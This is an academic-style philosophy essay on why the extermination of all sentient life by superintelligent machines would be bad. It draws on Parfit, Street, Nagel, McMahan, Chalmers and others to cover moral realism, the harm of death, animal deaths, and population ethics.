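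Natural selection explains our horror at the deaths of our own children more easily than it explains why anyone would mind the death of the last herring. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer made a similar point in 2012 in defence of Sidgwick, arguing that evolution does not readily explain an equal concern for everyone's good, so reason may have led us to it. Street could reply that we came to care about the herring by extending our concern for ourselves and our relatives for the sake of consistency. If we had no grounds for trusting the original concern, extending it would not give us any.

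Pain looks like the realist's best example, and Street argues about it at length. If a creature can be in pain without feeling any urge to make the sensation stop, then a patient with a broken leg who takes a miracle drug might be in pain and thoroughly enjoy it. It is hard to believe that the sensation itself would still give him a reason to get rid of it. If instead the urge is part of what makes the sensation a pain, then the badness of pain depends on an evaluative attitude, and realism about pain is false.

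Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, thinks this is a straw man. He argues that Nagel and Parfit never claimed that pain would be bad for a creature that didn't mind it even in this immediate, unreflective way. He takes them to mean that its badness doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs or judgements about it. That seems the more useful way to define realism. A burning animal's distress can then be part of what makes the destruction of sentient life bad, without the badness depending on anyone's opinion of the destruction.

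A popular realist reply to the wider argument doesn't rely on tracking. David Enoch (2010) assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection led our ancestors to value survival, since those who valued it tended to survive. On that assumption, their beliefs about survival were largely true, and they needed no special power to detect value. Critics say that Enoch assumes the kind of judgement that Street questioned. A cult that taught its children that hats are sacred could likewise argue that, since hats are sacred, the children's upbringing led them to the truth. Enoch can answer that we always have to rely on a faculty when we defend it, and that opticians use their eyes to study eyes. But opticians sometimes discover that our eyes deceive us, whereas it is hard to imagine anyone starting from Enoch's assumption and discovering that they had been wrong to value survival.

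Skarsaune tries to get around this by arguing that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma if a certain normative claim is true, and the other side if it is false. Either way, he argues, the dilemma raises no new problem for them. Artiga (2015) defends the tracking account itself in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, arguing that the three main objections to it are all flawed.

Another common response is that Street's argument proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a Harvard course, argues that if she has refuted realism about reasons for action, she has also refuted realism about reasons for belief. Yet whether fossils are evidence for evolution hardly seems to depend on our attitudes. Street has since accepted this consequence, but people who find it incredible have good reason to think her argument goes wrong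 somewhere, even if they can't say where.

Street's sceptical conclusion threatens only realists, and she recommends that they escape it by giving up realism. She isn't arguing that the end of sentient life wouldn't be bad. An anti-realist can go on condemning it as before, but someone who accepts her premises and remains a realist ought to doubt whether it would be bad, along with almost everything else they believe about value.

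Most philosophers are not convinced by anti-realism. In the latest PhilPapers survey, from 2020, 62% of the 1,719 people who answered the question accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. On a more detailed question, which had 1,024 answers and let respondents choose more than one view, 32% favoured naturalist realism, 27% non-naturalism, 21% constructivism, 11% expressivism and 5% error theory. Only about 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey, so these figures may not be representative, and majority opinion is weak evidence about who is right. But few respondents favoured error theory, the only one of the five views on which it could never be true that the destruction would be bad.

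### Machines that disagree

A machine that had killed or enslaved everyone might approve of what it had done. It might also be far more intelligent than any human, and we usually take disagreement from someone much cleverer seriously. How much weight its approval should have depends on how intelligence is related to values. Chalmers contrasts two views of this when he asks whether intelligent machines would be safe. Hume thought that a being could have any values, however intelligent and rational it was. Kant thought that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. Chalmers says that if Kant is right, and if intelligence goes along with rationality, we can expect a "morality explosion" to accompany the intelligence explosion, resulting in machines that are "supermoral" and presumably benign.

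If Hume is right, the machine's approval is no evidence about whether the outcome is good. It shows only what the machine's design or training led it to want. Engineers could have given an equally intelligent machine the opposite goals, and it would have opposed the outcome just as firmly.

If Kant is right, the machine's approval might be evidence that destroying all sentient life would not be bad. If you are 99% sure that it would be bad, and you think the machine gets questions like this right nine times out of ten, learning that it approves should lower your confidence to about 92%. The machine would have to be right 99 times out of 100 for its approval to lower your confidence to 50%.

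But it is hard to see how we could know that a machine was so reliable about values. A good record in physics would not establish this, and approving of the killing would be evidence against it. If a brilliant accountant told you that there is nothing wrong with murder, you would probably doubt the accountant's moral judgment rather than accept the claim. A Kantian has a particular reason to doubt the machine. If fully rational beings are moral, and killing everyone is monstrous, then a machine that kills everyone is not fully rational, however good it is at physics.

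Chalmers sees several ways the Kantian optimism could fail. A being might be intelligent without being rational, or Kant might have meant a special sort of rationality that already includes morality and need not come with intelligence. Chalmers is more sympathetic to Hume but says he can't be certain. Replying to commentaries, he suggests that minds so far beyond ours are likely to have philosophical insights "that we simply have not anticipated". He also notes that the superintelligent beings imagined by one commentator, Murray Shanahan, seem to share Shanahan's own Wittgensteinian and Buddhist views. By the same reasoning, Chalmers jokes, they will certainly be dualists like him. People who predict what a perfectly wise machine would think of human extinction are also liable to project their own views onto it.

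The disagreement between Hume and Kant is separate from the one between anti-realists and realists. Chalmers uses "values" to cover goals, desires and preferences. A machine could have the goal of killing every sentient creature while knowing that this would be bad, just as a person can know that smoking is bad for them and still smoke. So someone can agree with Hume that intelligence does not determine a machine's goals and with Parfit that there are objective truths about what is bad. Someone can also follow Kant in connecting reason with morality while denying that values exist independently of reasoning beings, as Korsgaard does.

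Chalmers's phrase "disaster (relative to our values)" is compatible with all these positions. The machine he describes might value scientific progress and be neutral about whether humans exist, without wanting to harm anybody. He would not expect humans to survive in the long run if it did. That would be a disaster by our standards, though it might be a great success by the machine's. A relativist would say there is nothing to add. A realist could agree with Chalmers and add that one of these sets of standards, ours or the machine's, is the right one.

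The phrase also doesn't mean the same thing as "subjectively bad". If a machine secretly destroyed prehistoric cave paintings that people value but will never see, the loss would be bad relative to those people's values, but it might not make anyone's life go worse.

It is also unclear which values count as ours. Chalmers admits that we desire some things that, on reflection, we would prefer not to desire. A machine that stopped people gambling might be bad relative to their current values but good relative to the values they would have after reflection. This matters less for the destruction of all sentient life, which nearly everyone opposes and most people would presumably still oppose after reflection.

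### Whether anti-realism makes it matter less

We may still have reason to worry about the end of the world even if nothing is objectively bad. R. M. Hare, an anti-realist, discusses a similar question in his essay *Nothing Matters*. A Swiss student staying with Hare's family in Oxford read a novel by Camus and announced that nothing mattered. Hare asked him what people are doing when they say that something matters, and the two agreed that such people are expressing concern about it. But the student was still concerned about many things, so he could hardly mean that nothing mattered to him. Hare thought the student had made a mistake about grammar, thinking of mattering as something that things do, like chattering.

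Hare then asked his readers to imagine one world with objective values built into it and another in which those values have been annihilated. People in both worlds go on caring about the same things, and Hare asked what the difference between the worlds would be. If there is none, people in the world without objective values would fight just as hard to stop the machines and be just as distraught if they failed.

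Mackie believed that there are no objective values, but he thought it would make a difference if there were. Something would then back up people's concerns, and a person could come to have the right concerns just by finding something out. A machine that was indifferent to suffering might be missing a fact about value, whereas without objective values it could know everything and be just as indifferent.

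In *If Nothing Matters* (2017), Guy Kahane argues that anyone who really came to believe that nothing is good or bad would lose their other evaluative beliefs, and that their concerns would probably fade as a result. He grants that if nothing mattered, that could not be bad, so there would be no point in fearing it. But if things do matter, wrongly believing that they don't could have terrible consequences, so he concludes that we have a practical reason to avoid that belief. People who had stopped caring whether anyone survived would be in a poor position to prevent the destruction of all sentient life.

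Kahane's worry applies to error theory, but not to anti-realism in general. Blackburn and Street agree with Parfit that plenty of things are bad, but disagree with him about what it is for something to be bad. Parfit thought this disagreement was momentous, and wrote that if there were no irreducibly normative truths, he and Sidgwick had wasted much of their lives. Even if that is true, it gives nobody a reason to mind less about extermination. Someone who is appalled by the idea and then converts to quasi-realism should still be appalled, because the creatures would suffer and die just the same.

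Parfit and Street would disagree about a machine that had thought everything through, consistently and with no factual errors, and still wanted every creature dead. Parfit could say that it was mistaken about what it had reason to do. In later work, Street discusses an imaginary Caligula who wants above all to torture people and whose values are perfectly coherent. She accepts that he has no reason to stop. She would presumably say the same about the machine, while insisting that *we* had every reason to stop it and that its plan was terrible. But she could not say that it had overlooked anything, so on her view we would have no argument that ought to change its mind.

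## What destruction would do to those who die

Whatever badness is, a machine that killed every sentient creature would presumably do something bad to the creatures it killed. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, much as we distinguish dying from being dead. Someone can dread a painful death without minding that they will someday not exist, or mind not existing even if their death is gentle. What happens to the victims is part of going extinct. Whether it is a further loss that no one comes after them is a separate question.

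Hardly anyone rejects what Torres calls the "consensus view", that human extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or involuntary early death. Even most people who would welcome a world without humans accept this, and they recommend having no children rather than killing anyone. Some people think these harms are only a small part of what would be bad about extinction, but Torres thinks, with some qualifications, that nothing else about it would be bad. On Torres's view, if a machine used good arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and the last people lived full and happy lives, our extinction need not be bad in any way.

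The hardest case for the consensus view is if machines kill everyone at once, painlessly and without warning. An ordinary painless murder leaves a grieving family and frightened neighbours, but here nobody survives to grieve or be afraid. So if this event is bad for anyone, it must be because dying early is bad for the person who dies, even if they never notice.

### Whether a painless death harms anyone

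In *Letter to Menoeceus*, the Greek philosopher Epicurus held that "death is nothing to us", because good and evil require awareness and death ends awareness. He also argued that we never exist at the same time as our own death, and he thought it foolish to fear something that won't hurt when it happens.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) fills in the steps that Epicurus left out. In simplified form, the argument is:

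1. The only things that are good or bad for a person in themselves are pleasant and painful experiences.
2. Anything else is good or bad for her only if it causes her to have such experiences.
3. Being dead is not an experience, and it doesn't cause her to have any.
4. So being dead is neither good nor bad for her.

Epicurus could agree that it would be terrible for people if machines burned them alive, because dying can hurt. But his argument applies fully to an instant death, which the victim doesn't experience. If he is right, machines could instantly kill all eight billion people without anything bad happening to any of them.

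The second step is the weakest. An anaesthetic is good for a patient because it prevents pain during surgery. If the same drug made him sleep through his daughter's wedding, it would be bad for him because he would miss the joy of being there. So things can be good or bad for us because of the experiences they prevent. Even someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter can accept this and therefore reject Epicurus's conclusion.

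On the deprivation account, death is bad for a person because it takes away good life they would otherwise have had. Nagel (1970), in *Death*, defends this account and also attacks the first step of the argument. He describes a man whose friends betray him and mock him behind his back but are always polite to his face. The man never finds out, yet Nagel thinks he is unfortunate. The badness of betrayal explains why finding out would make him unhappy, rather than the other way round. Nagel also imagines an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented baby. We pity him, though we don't pity babies, because we are thinking of the person he was and the life he could now be leading.

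We usually measure a deprivation by comparing the person's whole life with the life they would otherwise have had. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Hilda dies painlessly at 25. Had she lived, she would have flourished for 25 years and then suffered for five. If we count each good year as 1 and each bad year as −1, she has lost 20. If the 25 years would have been bad and the last five good, her death leaves her 20 better off. On this account, instant destruction would be a mercy for someone about to begin months of agony, but a grave loss for the many people who had good years ahead.

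The deprivation account also explains how Chalmers can call destruction bad for people when it leaves no people. Those who were alive beforehand lose something, even though they don't survive. Nagel contrasts people who die with the children Beethoven never had. Never being born was not a misfortune for those children, because there is nobody who missed out.

It is less clear which alternative life we should use for the comparison. I would be better off as a genius, but not being one hardly seems to harm me. Nagel accepts that missing out on a possibility is no misfortune if the possibility is too remote, but he is unsure where to draw the line. People generally think it tragic that Keats died in his twenties but not that Tolstoy died at 82. Nagel suspects that this only reflects what we are used to, and that if people normally lived for a thousand years, we would think it a tragedy to die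 at 80. This matters for death by superintelligent machine, because a machine able to kill everyone might also have been able to cure ageing. Its victims may have lost a few decades each, or many centuries, depending on whether a cure they never received counts as a real possibility.

### When the harm happens

If you catch flu on Monday and fall ill on Wednesday, you are worse off on Wednesday. It is harder to say when an instant death makes someone worse off. It can't be while she is dying, because she feels nothing and it is over at once.

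Neil Feit and Ben Bradley argue that someone who dies is worse off afterwards, during the years she would have enjoyed. But she no longer exists then, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it makes no sense to ask how well off she is. A bag of concrete isn't happy, unhappy or anywhere in between, and the same seems to be true of a corpse.

George Pitcher suggested that death can harm people before it happens, by thwarting desires they already have. Suppose a man spends the spring writing a novel and machines kill him in June. It was already true in the spring that he would never finish it. Pitcher's account doesn't require the killing to affect the past, but it works only for victims who have plans, so it wouldn't explain how death could harm a sheep.

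Fred Feldman answers that the harm of death has no date. To say that death was bad for a woman is to say that her life as a whole contained less good than it would have if she had lived on, and that comparison isn't tied to a particular day. Nagel's example is that Abraham Lincoln was taller than Louis XIV, though not at any particular time. Feldman's answer seems the best one, since it doesn't require corpses to be badly off and it works for sheep. An Epicurean who insists that every harm must have a date needs a reason that doesn't already assume that all harms are experiences. Killing everyone doesn't make the problem any harder, because a woman who dies fifty years early loses those years whether or not anybody else is alive during them.

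Lucretius, a Roman follower of Epicurus, argued that it makes no sense to mind not existing after death when we don't mind not having existed before birth. One could say the same about the planet, since few people are upset that the Earth had no creatures that could feel for billions of years. Nagel replies that a person could have lived longer but couldn't have been born much earlier, because that would have been someone else. So an early death deprives her of years she could have had, but her date of birth doesn't. In a footnote he admits to doubts. If people grew from spores that could have hatched thousands of years sooner, a late hatching might deprive them of just as much life, but he thinks they wouldn't feel about it as many people feel about death. He concludes that the deprivation account leaves something out. He may be right, but that doesn't help Epicurus, who needs to show that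 death deprives us of nothing.

### What animals would lose

A cow can lose something by dying even if she doesn't understand death. She may be unable to think about next summer, but if she dies tonight, she won't live through it. The philosopher Andy Lamey argues that killing can harm animals even if they have no desires about the future and no idea of themselves as lasting through time. Anyone who kills them therefore needs a justification.

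It is harder to say how much they lose. If we go only by the amount of good life ahead, the worst time to die is immediately after coming into existence, so a fetus loses more than a young adult does. Jeff McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, finds this deeply implausible. He thinks the strength of an individual's interest in a future benefit depends on the size of the benefit and on how closely the individual is now tied to its future self at the time of the benefit. A person is tied to her future self when she will remember what she is doing today, fulfil desires she has now, or keep the same beliefs and character. If her brain merely remains capable of consciousness, the tie is much weaker. A fetus has at most very weak ties to its future self, so death is a much smaller misfortune for it than for a young adult.

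McMahan doesn't give a formula, but we can illustrate the effect by multiplying the two factors with invented numbers. Suppose a woman of 20 would have had 60 more good years, and a mouse would have had one. If only good years count, and a mouse's are as good as a woman's, she loses 60 times as much as the mouse. If we also rate the strength of her ties to her future at 0.8 and the mouse's at 0.1, she loses 480 times as much.

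According to a review of McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he considers killing animals serious but thinks other interests can outweigh the harm. One can doubt whether weak ties should reduce the harm this much, because a dog would enjoy tomorrow's walk just as much even if it wouldn't remember today's. McMahan answers that a fetus's death is much like its never having existed, but this seems less convincing for a dog that has recognised its owner every evening for six years.

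Weak ties to one's future matter less for pain. McMahan imagines that someone is going to erase all your memories, beliefs and desires and then immediately torture your body. He thinks you would still have reason to fear the torture. So even an animal with almost no ties to its distant future has a strong interest in not suffering in the next few minutes. If the machines killed such an animal painfully, the pain might be worse for it than the death.

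Nobody knows how many sentient animals there are. Corey Callaghan and colleagues estimated in 2021 that there are about 50 billion wild birds, though with a very wide margin of error. In 2022, Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or roughly 2.5 million per person. Both teams extrapolated from places where people had counted the animals to the rest of the world. It is even less certain which animals can feel. If ants can, there are at least 400,000 times as many sentient animals as wild birds.

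Counting animals' deaths could change the assessment of the harm. Suppose that ants are sentient and that an ant's death is one millionth as bad as a person's. If we can add up harms to different individuals, the deaths of all the ants would be two and a half times as bad as the deaths of all the humans. Some people will take that as a reason not to add up harms this way. Others will doubt that ants, or wild animals generally, have lives good enough for death to deprive them of anything.

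### Knowing that everything is ending

If the machines took weeks to kill everyone, people would realise what was happening. This knowledge could cause suffering that other disasters do not, a claim Torres calls the no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis. When something goes badly wrong, we tell each other that it's not the end of the world. Someone dying in an earthquake can hope that their children will survive and rebuild the town. Neither thought would comfort people who knew that everyone was about to die. Torres traces the idea back to Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), whose narrator outlives the rest of humanity after a plague and is crushed by loneliness.

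In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks you to imagine that you will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He thinks that most of us would still be horrified and would lose interest in much of what we now do. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in working on a treatment that would take decades to develop.

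Some of the horror would be for the people the asteroid kills. To set that aside, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity is going to die out because people have become infertile. He expects we would still despair, even though nobody would die early.

This is a conjecture about how people would react, and he may exaggerate. People who learn that they have a year to live often find plenty worth doing, although they usually expect others to outlive them. His conjecture is most convincing for projects that need a future, such as medical research, and less so for pleasures like swimming or listening to music. Knowing what was coming would also give people a chance to say goodbye. But many would probably feel hopelessness as well as fear and pain. Animals wouldn't feel this hopelessness, since a dog can be terrified by explosions but can't despair about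 the extinction of its species.

Scheffler's researcher might lose something even if she never learned what was coming. McMahan thinks death is bad mainly because of what it deprives us of, but that it can also affect the meaning and value of the life before it. If machines kill everyone in an instant the day before she completes a cure, her twenty years of work will have helped nobody. That seems bad for her in addition to the loss of her remaining years.

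Destroying everyone could also harm people who are already dead. Nagel thinks that breaking a promise to a dying man after his death injures him. If so, destroying everyone might harm a woman who died last year after devoting her life to founding a school. Ernest Partridge disagreed, arguing that nothing that happens after a person's death can change any moment of their life, but he thought we can wrong the dead without harming them.

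### Wronging people as well as harming them

Killing people can also wrong them while harming them very little. McMahan gives the example of a man who cannot live for more than another day and will spend it lying in bed. Killing him painlessly would take almost nothing from him, but McMahan still thinks it would be seriously wrong, because it would fail to respect him as an autonomous person with rights.

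Suppose an asteroid is going to kill all of us tomorrow, and a machine painlessly kills us today. If we measure the harm by comparing our lives with the lives we would otherwise have had, each of us has lost one day. But if the machine's designers had planned this without asking anyone, it would be absurd to conclude that they had done nothing worse than take a day from each of us.

The consensus view refers to *involuntary* early death, which already suggests that consent matters. A person who chooses to die at 40 may lose as many good years as a person who is murdered at 40. If the murder is worse, part of the reason is that the victim did not consent. An Epicurean might condemn instant destruction on the same grounds, holding that death harms nobody but that killing people without their consent is still wrong. They would then have to explain why people have a right not to be killed if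 being killed does not harm them.

If the machine understands nothing, only its builders can have wronged anyone. They did so if they knew it might kill everyone and went ahead without the consent of the people at risk. McMahan's argument from respect covers only persons, so on his view the builders would not wrong a cow in this way, though they might still owe some justification for killing her. Tom Regan believed that many animals have rights. If he was right, the builders would wrong the cow too, even if she felt nothing when she died.

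## What would be lost because no one came after

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asks which of the two differences is greater. He expects most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, a guess that psychologists have since tested. He himself thinks the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

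Parfit's reason is what could come afterwards, not the number of deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and killing everyone would add only 80 million. But the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that possible history were squeezed into a day, everything so far would take less than a second. Descendants of the 99% war's survivors could live through the rest of that history.

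Parfit expects two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of all the happiness that future people would have had. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care more about what Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the arts, the sciences, and progress towards a just world. They would expect the greatest achievements of these kinds to come in future centuries. Parfit's favourite candidate is ethics, his own subject. He says that many people have studied it systematically without religion only since about 1960, so its best work may be still to come.

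Parfit's ranking depends on the survivors recovering. If 80 million survivors doubled their numbers every 35 years, the population would return to 8 billion in about 230 years, a very short time in a history of a billion years. But if peace gave humanity a 90% chance of a long future and a war that killed 99% of people cut this to 30%, the first 7.92 billion deaths would remove 60 percentage points of that chance, and the last 80 million only 30. Parfit is right, roughly, only if the survivors would have more than half the chance of a long future that humanity would have had in peace.

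Sidgwick had reached a similar conclusion without imagining a war. He saw nothing wrong with one person choosing celibacy, but wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be, for a utilitarian, "the greatest of conceivable crimes". No one would have to suffer or die early, so the crime would consist entirely in the absence of the people who would have been born.

Torres calls positions like Sidgwick's further-loss views, because on these views there is something bad about being extinct as well as about going extinct. Torres's own position, that only going extinct can be bad, is an equivalence view. On a graph of a catastrophe's badness against the number of deaths, both camps would draw a line that rises until the last person dies. For equivalence theorists the line would then level off, while for further-loss theorists it would jump. If Parfit is right about the size of the loss,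 the jump would be far larger than the entire rise before it.

The jump can't represent harm to the people who never live, because, as Nagel said of the children Beethoven never had, there is nobody who missed out. In Chalmers's terms, the deaths would be both subjectively and objectively bad, but it seems the absence of future people could be bad only objectively, unless people alive now also have a stake in it.

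### Counting the people who might have lived

In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated how many people might never be born because of a nuclear war. He assumed that humanity would otherwise last for 10 million years, with a constant population of about five billion and an average lifespan of 100 years. Ten million years contain 100,000 such lifetimes, which makes 500 trillion people.

If machines killed all 8 billion of us, Sagan's figure of 500 trillion future people would mean 62,500 people who never lived for each person who died. In Parfit's comparison, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion people. Killing the remaining 80 million would end those lives and prevent 500 trillion more, a loss about 63,000 times as large. The slow recovery after the 99% war makes little difference, since a smaller population for 230 years would mean roughly 15 billion fewer lives, or 0.003% of Sagan's total.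 These sums count a life that never begins as equal to a life cut short, which equivalence theorists deny.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a far larger estimate of at least 10^58 possible future people, which is more than 10^48 for each person now alive. To reach that number, our descendants would have to spread across the universe, surround stars with structures that capture their light, and use the energy to run enormous computers. Most of these people would be simulations living inside the computers.

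Sagan assumes only that things carry on roughly as they are. Bostrom's figure also requires that a simulation can be a person. Chalmers thinks it can, but if simulations feel nothing, those computers would contain no welfare. Someone might therefore give Bostrom's future only one chance in a trillion trillion. Multiplying 10^58 by that chance still leaves 10^34 expected lives, about 20 million trillion times as many as Sagan's. An argument that uses such figures depends almost entirely on the future its author considers least likely. That is a good reason to distrust the multiplication, but not to dismiss Sagan's total, which needs no new technology.

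### What the total view commits us to

On the total view, a happy person born in the year 9,000,000 adds as much to the sum of welfare as an equally happy person today. Even if each future life were worth only a thousandth as much as the rest of a life cut short now, Sagan's 500 trillion would outweigh the 8 billion deaths by more than 60 to one. If future lives would have been good on the whole, then on this view Chalmers's "would be bad" is an enormous understatement.

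The best-known objection to the total view is what Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. Kitcher (2000), in *Parfit's Puzzle*, gives the example of ten billion people with lives of very high quality. If value is just a total, a world like that is worse than one with vastly more people whose lives are barely worth living. Suppose each of the ten billion has a welfare of 100, for a total of one trillion. Two trillion people with a welfare of 1 each would have a total of two trillion, so their world would be twice as good.

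A second problem concerns the people alive now. Suppose a machine could kill four billion of us and thereby raise humanity's chance of Sagan's future by one in 100,000. That would add five billion expected lives, so if all lives count equally, the massacre would be better on the total view than leaving everyone alone. Someone who holds this view can still say the massacre would be wrong because it would violate the victims' rights. But they have to call it an improvement, and the larger the future they imagine, the smaller the increase in its probability that could outweigh the deaths of everyone now living.

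Parfit did not accept the total view. He wanted a theory, which he called Theory X, that would explain what is bad about extinction without leading to the repugnant conclusion, and he admitted that he had not found it. So he was more confident that the end of humanity would be a vast loss than he was in any principle that could explain why. That isn't unreasonable, since people knew that apples fall long before they had a theory of gravity. But he gave those who don't share his confidence no principle that might change their minds.

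### Nobody for whom it would be worse

On a person-affecting view, the 8 billion deaths count but the 500 trillion future lives do not, since people who never exist are not worse off. Parfit (2017) points out that, on such narrow principles, it would not be wrong for all of us to choose to have no children and so end human history. He calls these principles "deeply mistaken", given what our successors might achieve in the next million or billion years. This will not persuade a committed defender of the view, because it denies what they believe.

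The non-identity problem is more troubling for them. Who someone is depends on when their parents conceived them. If your parents had waited a year, they would have had a different child. Parfit imagines a community choosing between two energy policies. The Risky Policy gives people a somewhat higher standard of living for two centuries, then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands. The choice also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after two centuries nobody alive would have existed under the safer policy. If the victims' lives were worth living until the catastrophe, the Risky Policy was not worse for any of them.

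Almost everyone believes there is something wrong with choosing the Risky Policy. Parfit agreed, but could not say what principle explained why. He even suggested hiding the problem, if possible, from officials deciding about nuclear energy, because they would probably decide better if they kept believing, falsely, that the risky option was against the victims' interests.

One solution is that, when the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if they are worse off than the other people would have been. This principle counts against the Risky Policy even if the policy harms no one. But it doesn't apply to extinction, where the number of future people falls to zero. So the non-identity problem seriously weakens the argument "it would be worse for no one, so it would not be worse", but it doesn't establish that a world without people would be worse.

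Jan Narveson, a utilitarian who rejected the total view, wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. This fits how most of us think about having children. A couple who decide not to have a child don't owe that child an apology, even if it would have had a wonderful life. Narveson concluded that humanity has no duty to keep itself going, and that it would not be bad if everyone freely decided to have no children.

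Most people who find this view attractive don't want to be neutral about making *miserable* people. If a couple knew that any child they had would live in constant agony, that would be a strong reason not to have one. Narveson can say that the child's misery would be bad for somebody, whereas the absence of a happy child is bad for nobody. But suppose that 1% of Sagan's 500 trillion people would have lives worse than nothing. If those 5 trillion terrible lives count against the future and the 495 trillion good ones don't count in its favour, it seems that humanity ought to die out to spare the 1%. Many who accept both judgements don't want to accept this conclusion, so they need to explain how good lives can offset bad ones without giving us a reason to create them.

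Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, approaches the question through contractualism. On T. M. Scanlon's version of this theory, an act is wrong if any principle that permitted it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that contractualists can admit only the last two, because these are harms to existing people, who could object to a principle that permitted them. The loss of civilisation is not in itself a burden on any individual, and people who never exist can't object to anything.

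Under contractualism, killing everyone alive would be gravely wrong. The theory's implications are harder to accept in gentler cases. If everyone happily agreed to take a pill that made them infertile and removed any regret about it, contractualism would give no grounds for objecting, even if humanity would otherwise have had a magnificent billion years ahead. But Finneron-Burns is writing about whether extinction would be wrong, not whether it would be bad. Scanlon meant his theory to cover only what people owe to one another, and he allowed that other things can matter too. A contractualist can therefore think the end of humanity would be a great pity while holding that it need not wrong anyone.

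### One future, six verdicts

In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) asks whether it would be better, in the agent-neutral sense, for humanity to survive. He compares possible worlds that share a past but differ in whether humans go extinct by some future date, which sets aside whether human history has been worthwhile so far. He counts every being that matters morally, so a future with contented humans and trillions of wretched farm animals might be bad.

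His survey covers many theories besides those of Sidgwick and Narveson, and an invented example shows how much some of them differ. Suppose that a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding has a welfare of zero, and that the people who have lived so far average 20. If humanity survives, 500 trillion more people will live, with an average of 10. Their lives will be decent but worse than ours, and will include some suffering.

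| Theory | What it looks at | This future compared with painless extinction now |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Sum of welfare | Better, by 5,000 trillion |
| Critical-level view, with the level at 15 | How far each new life is above or below 15 | Worse, by 2,500 trillion |
| Average view | Average welfare of everyone who ever lives | Worse, because the average falls from 20 to about 10 |
| Negative utilitarianism | Suffering only | Worse, because it adds suffering |
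| Narrow person-affecting view | Whether anyone would be worse off | No worse and no better |
| Perfectionism | Achievements such as science and art | Better, if the future contains great ones |

On the critical-level view, a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above a fixed level. This avoids the repugnant conclusion, because adding a huge population with lives barely worth living makes the world worse. But it also implies that adding a life can make the world worse even if the person living it is glad to be alive. The average view also avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it makes the value of our survival depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which seems irrelevant.

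The verdicts change if the future is better. Raise its average welfare from 10 to 30, and the total, critical-level and average views all agree that survival would be a great improvement. Only the negative utilitarian still says it would be worse. So part of the disagreement about extinction is really about how good the future would be. Mogensen notes that Parfit, in the last book he published in his lifetime, thought that our descendants might make the future very good, and remarks that "might" is a long way from "will". (Some philosophers, such as David Benatar, think it would be better if there were no more people at all.)

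### Losses that are not losses of happiness

Many people think that a list of lost future welfare leaves out what would be sad about the end of humanity. Scheffler imagines a cancer researcher who loses interest in her work when she learns that nobody will benefit from it. He thinks that valuing something normally means wanting it to last. Someone who loves music or comedy can hardly be indifferent to the prospect that nobody will ever sing or tell a joke again. The dancing, friendship and family celebrations that people value would disappear too.

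The New Statesman's review of his book highlights two of his conclusions. The first is that we have more reason than we realised to care about the future, so we should take threats such as nuclear war even more seriously. The second is that we depend on future people, as they depend on us, if much of what we do would seem pointless without successors. This reverses the usual picture of present people making sacrifices for future people. It also gives people alive now a stake in the future, so its loss could be subjectively bad after all. It is less clear that the alien astronomer has any reason to share their regret, unless singing and jokes are worth preserving whether or not anyone values them.

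Others say that humanity itself has that kind of worth. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, groups several such accounts as "additional value" views, since they add something to the value of future people's welfare. One is Johann Frick's view that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable as an end and not just for what it produces. We might think the same of a language or a species of tiger. He thinks anyone who properly appreciates such a thing will be disposed to help it survive. According to Fanciullo, Frick concedes that this disposition can give way if future lives would be very bad. Scheffler has also moved in this direction, arguing in 2018 that the value of humanity gives us reasons, independent of our attachments, to extend the chain of generations in conditions where people can flourish.

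Final value explains the jump in the graph without implying that there should be as many people as possible. A million people living well might preserve humanity as successfully as a hundred billion, so the view has no repugnant implications. But if that is right, final value alone gives little reason to oppose the 99% war, which would leave 80 million people. It has to be combined with a separate principle about how many people die.

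Fanciullo thinks that views of this kind look more plausible at first than the view that only future welfare counts, but he argues that they cannot plausibly resolve conflicts between humanity's value and people's welfare. Such a conflict would arise if humanity could last for another million years, but everyone born from now on would have a life slightly worse than nothing. If humanity's final value outweighs their misery, we should bring trillions of unfortunate people into existence to keep humanity going. If even the slightest misery outweighs it, final value is only a tie-breaker. Any view in between needs an exchange rate between humanity's survival and people's welfare. Valued at a million happy lives, survival would count for almost nothing next to Sagan's 500 trillion, but valued at 500 trillion, it could justify an enormous amount of unhappiness.

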